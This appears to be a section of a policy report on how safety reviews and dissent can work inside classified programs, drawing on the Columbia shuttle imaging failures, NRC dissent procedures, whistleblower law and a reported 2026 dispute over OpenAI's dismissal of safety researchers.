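The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for these images and eight other missed opportunities to learn about the damage. Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, received the first request on January 17. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* notes that Hale had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to ask for military images. On January 22 he asked a military representative to start planning, and within an hour the military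 was working out which equipment could take the pictures. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

Linda Ham, who led the team managing the flight, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images. None of them named one. She did not ask the engineers who were analyzing the strike, although two of the three requests had come from their team. Those engineers then heard that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". To show that need, they had to judge the damage without the images they wanted for that purpose. The investigators concluded that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by making engineers show that the shuttle was unsafe.

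Secrecy made this worse, because nobody in the flight's operational chain of command had the clearance needed to know what the military's imaging systems could do. Hale had a clearance but was apparently not an exception, perhaps because he worked outside that chain or because the imaging systems required further access. Managers said that earlier images had not been very good, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its main contractors had asked how good new ones would be, and wrote that the managers were deciding "based on little or no knowledge".

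A manager without a clearance could still have asked the military whether its pictures would show a hole in the wing, so clearances were only part of the problem. According to notes investigators obtained, Ham also said that nobody could do anything about damage even if they saw it. Another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had been certain of catastrophic damage before the seventh day of the flight, which was the day NASA cancelled the request for pictures.

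Any of the three rules would probably have helped. If managers had treated the wing's safety as unproven, they would have had a reason to get the pictures. A cleared official could have attested that the images would be sharp enough, without revealing which satellite or telescope would take them. If someone had needed to sign for the risk, that person would have had to write down that nobody had seen the damage. The official minutes of the managers' January 24 meeting did not mention the foam strike, although the managers had discussed it.

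An access record would have helped too. The three requests went through different people, and the engineers mistook the cancellation for a final answer to their own request. Route Fifty's *Crash probe panel urges in-flight shuttle imagery* (2003) reports that by April 2003 the investigators had recommended that NASA make images from orbit a standard requirement for every flight, which would remove the need to ask for them.

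### Dissent from inside a compartment

Rodney Rocha, who made the third request, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. An engineer in a compartment might also see a danger that the board has missed, and would need a way to report it that does not require unusual courage.

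The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has two formal procedures for dissent. Staff who disagree with a draft can file a *non-concurrence* before the agency settles its position, although the NRC expects them to try talking informally with their supervisor first. Once the position is final, they can file a *differing professional opinion*, which is also open to contractors (NRC, 2015).

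NRC (2010) lists the papers from one case by date, and they show how the process works. The dissenter filed an opinion on May 30, 2006. The agency set up a panel in July, the panel reported in October, and a manager made a decision on December 18. The dissenter appealed a month later. The manager's office then had to state its views on the disputed points, and the file went to the agency's top staff official in February 2007.

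The decision alone took 202 days. The rules at the time (NRC, 2004) set a limit of 120 days but allowed extensions for complex cases. At that pace, a decision on a dissent can easily come too late. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC’s Decision Making*, describes a dispute over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded. The license let the reactor run for 10 days with one generator, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. NRC staff filed differing opinions against the agency's approval, but a review as slow as the 2006 one would have ended months after the 62 days.

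NRC (2023) added a faster process and new time goals. The procedure still needed work two years later, when it was one of the topics at a workshop described in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). The panels are also not fully independent. In *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (Leeds, 2008), the head of the NRC's reactor office appoints three people to examine an objection to how the agency's own staff were closing a safety issue.

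A classified program could copy the written opinion, the panel and the appeal, and staff the panel with people who already have access. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel that must resolve disputes, not just record them, and a representative who can speak for the dissenter without naming them. In a compartment of twelve people, though, the manager could probably guess who had complained.

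For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

An engineer may also need a route outside the program. Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" about classified activities to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. But in 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, initially withheld a complaint that the inspector general had found credible. The law also excludes differences of opinion about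 public policy, and an agency might count a dispute over whether a model is safe enough as one.

The protections for contractors, who would include most AI companies' engineers, have more gaps. One law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report a danger to the public, but it gives them no new right to disclose classified information and excludes work for intelligence agencies. A separate law protects intelligence contractors but leaves enforcement to the president, so an engineer who lost her job might not be able to sue.

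She would also have to find someone who is legally allowed to hear her concern. Her senator usually would not have access to the program, and an investigator in the inspector general's office might not either. The briefing that admits people to a compartment should therefore name at least two people outside the program who have access to it and can hear safety concerns.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

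If a program punishes someone for mishandling secrets and insists that safety had nothing to do with it, outsiders may be unable to tell whether this is true. OpenAI faced such doubts in October 2026, after it dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

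OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three dismissed researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. In a public statement on October 9, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not publish specific reasons.

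The three gave a different account in a four-page letter and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of getting into an executive's e-mail. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news outlet.

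The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details of a personnel case, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. By Wang's account, the accusation against her had nothing to do with METR. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work. OpenAI agreed in November to let METR staff work inside the company, which is some evidence against the fear that the work would end, but not against the fear that it would be restricted.

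Forlini reports that the researchers say current employees are now afraid to speak up. A classified program could reduce that fear by writing down in advance what its staff may tell a reviewer. If the program then accused someone of telling the reviewer too much, an official outside the program should decide the case and give the person written reasons. The reviewer should also be able to tell that official what she received, since she may be the only witness who does not work for the program.

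### Signs of a failing review

A board can spot some failing reviews from the access record, without seeing any secrets. One sign is a refusal attributed only to "security" or "the program" instead of a named person. The reviewer then has nobody to question, and the official who hears appeals cannot tell whether the person who refused had the authority. The board should send such entries back before it votes.

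Another sign is that the builders wrote every summary. A team that overlooked a hazard in its work will probably leave it out of the summary too. Unless a cleared outsider has checked the summaries against the originals, the board should mark claims that rest on them as unseen, however detailed the summaries are.

The board should worry most when a reviewer cannot say what she did not see. Before the vote, it should ask her to name the most important missing evidence and the claim it affects. The reviewer of the planning tool could answer at once that she never saw the measurements of the model's internals, which bear on claim 3. A reviewer who answers "nothing" may have had excellent access, or may not know which compartments exist. The board should then ask the central office how many compartments hold evidence about the model, and compare the answer with her record.
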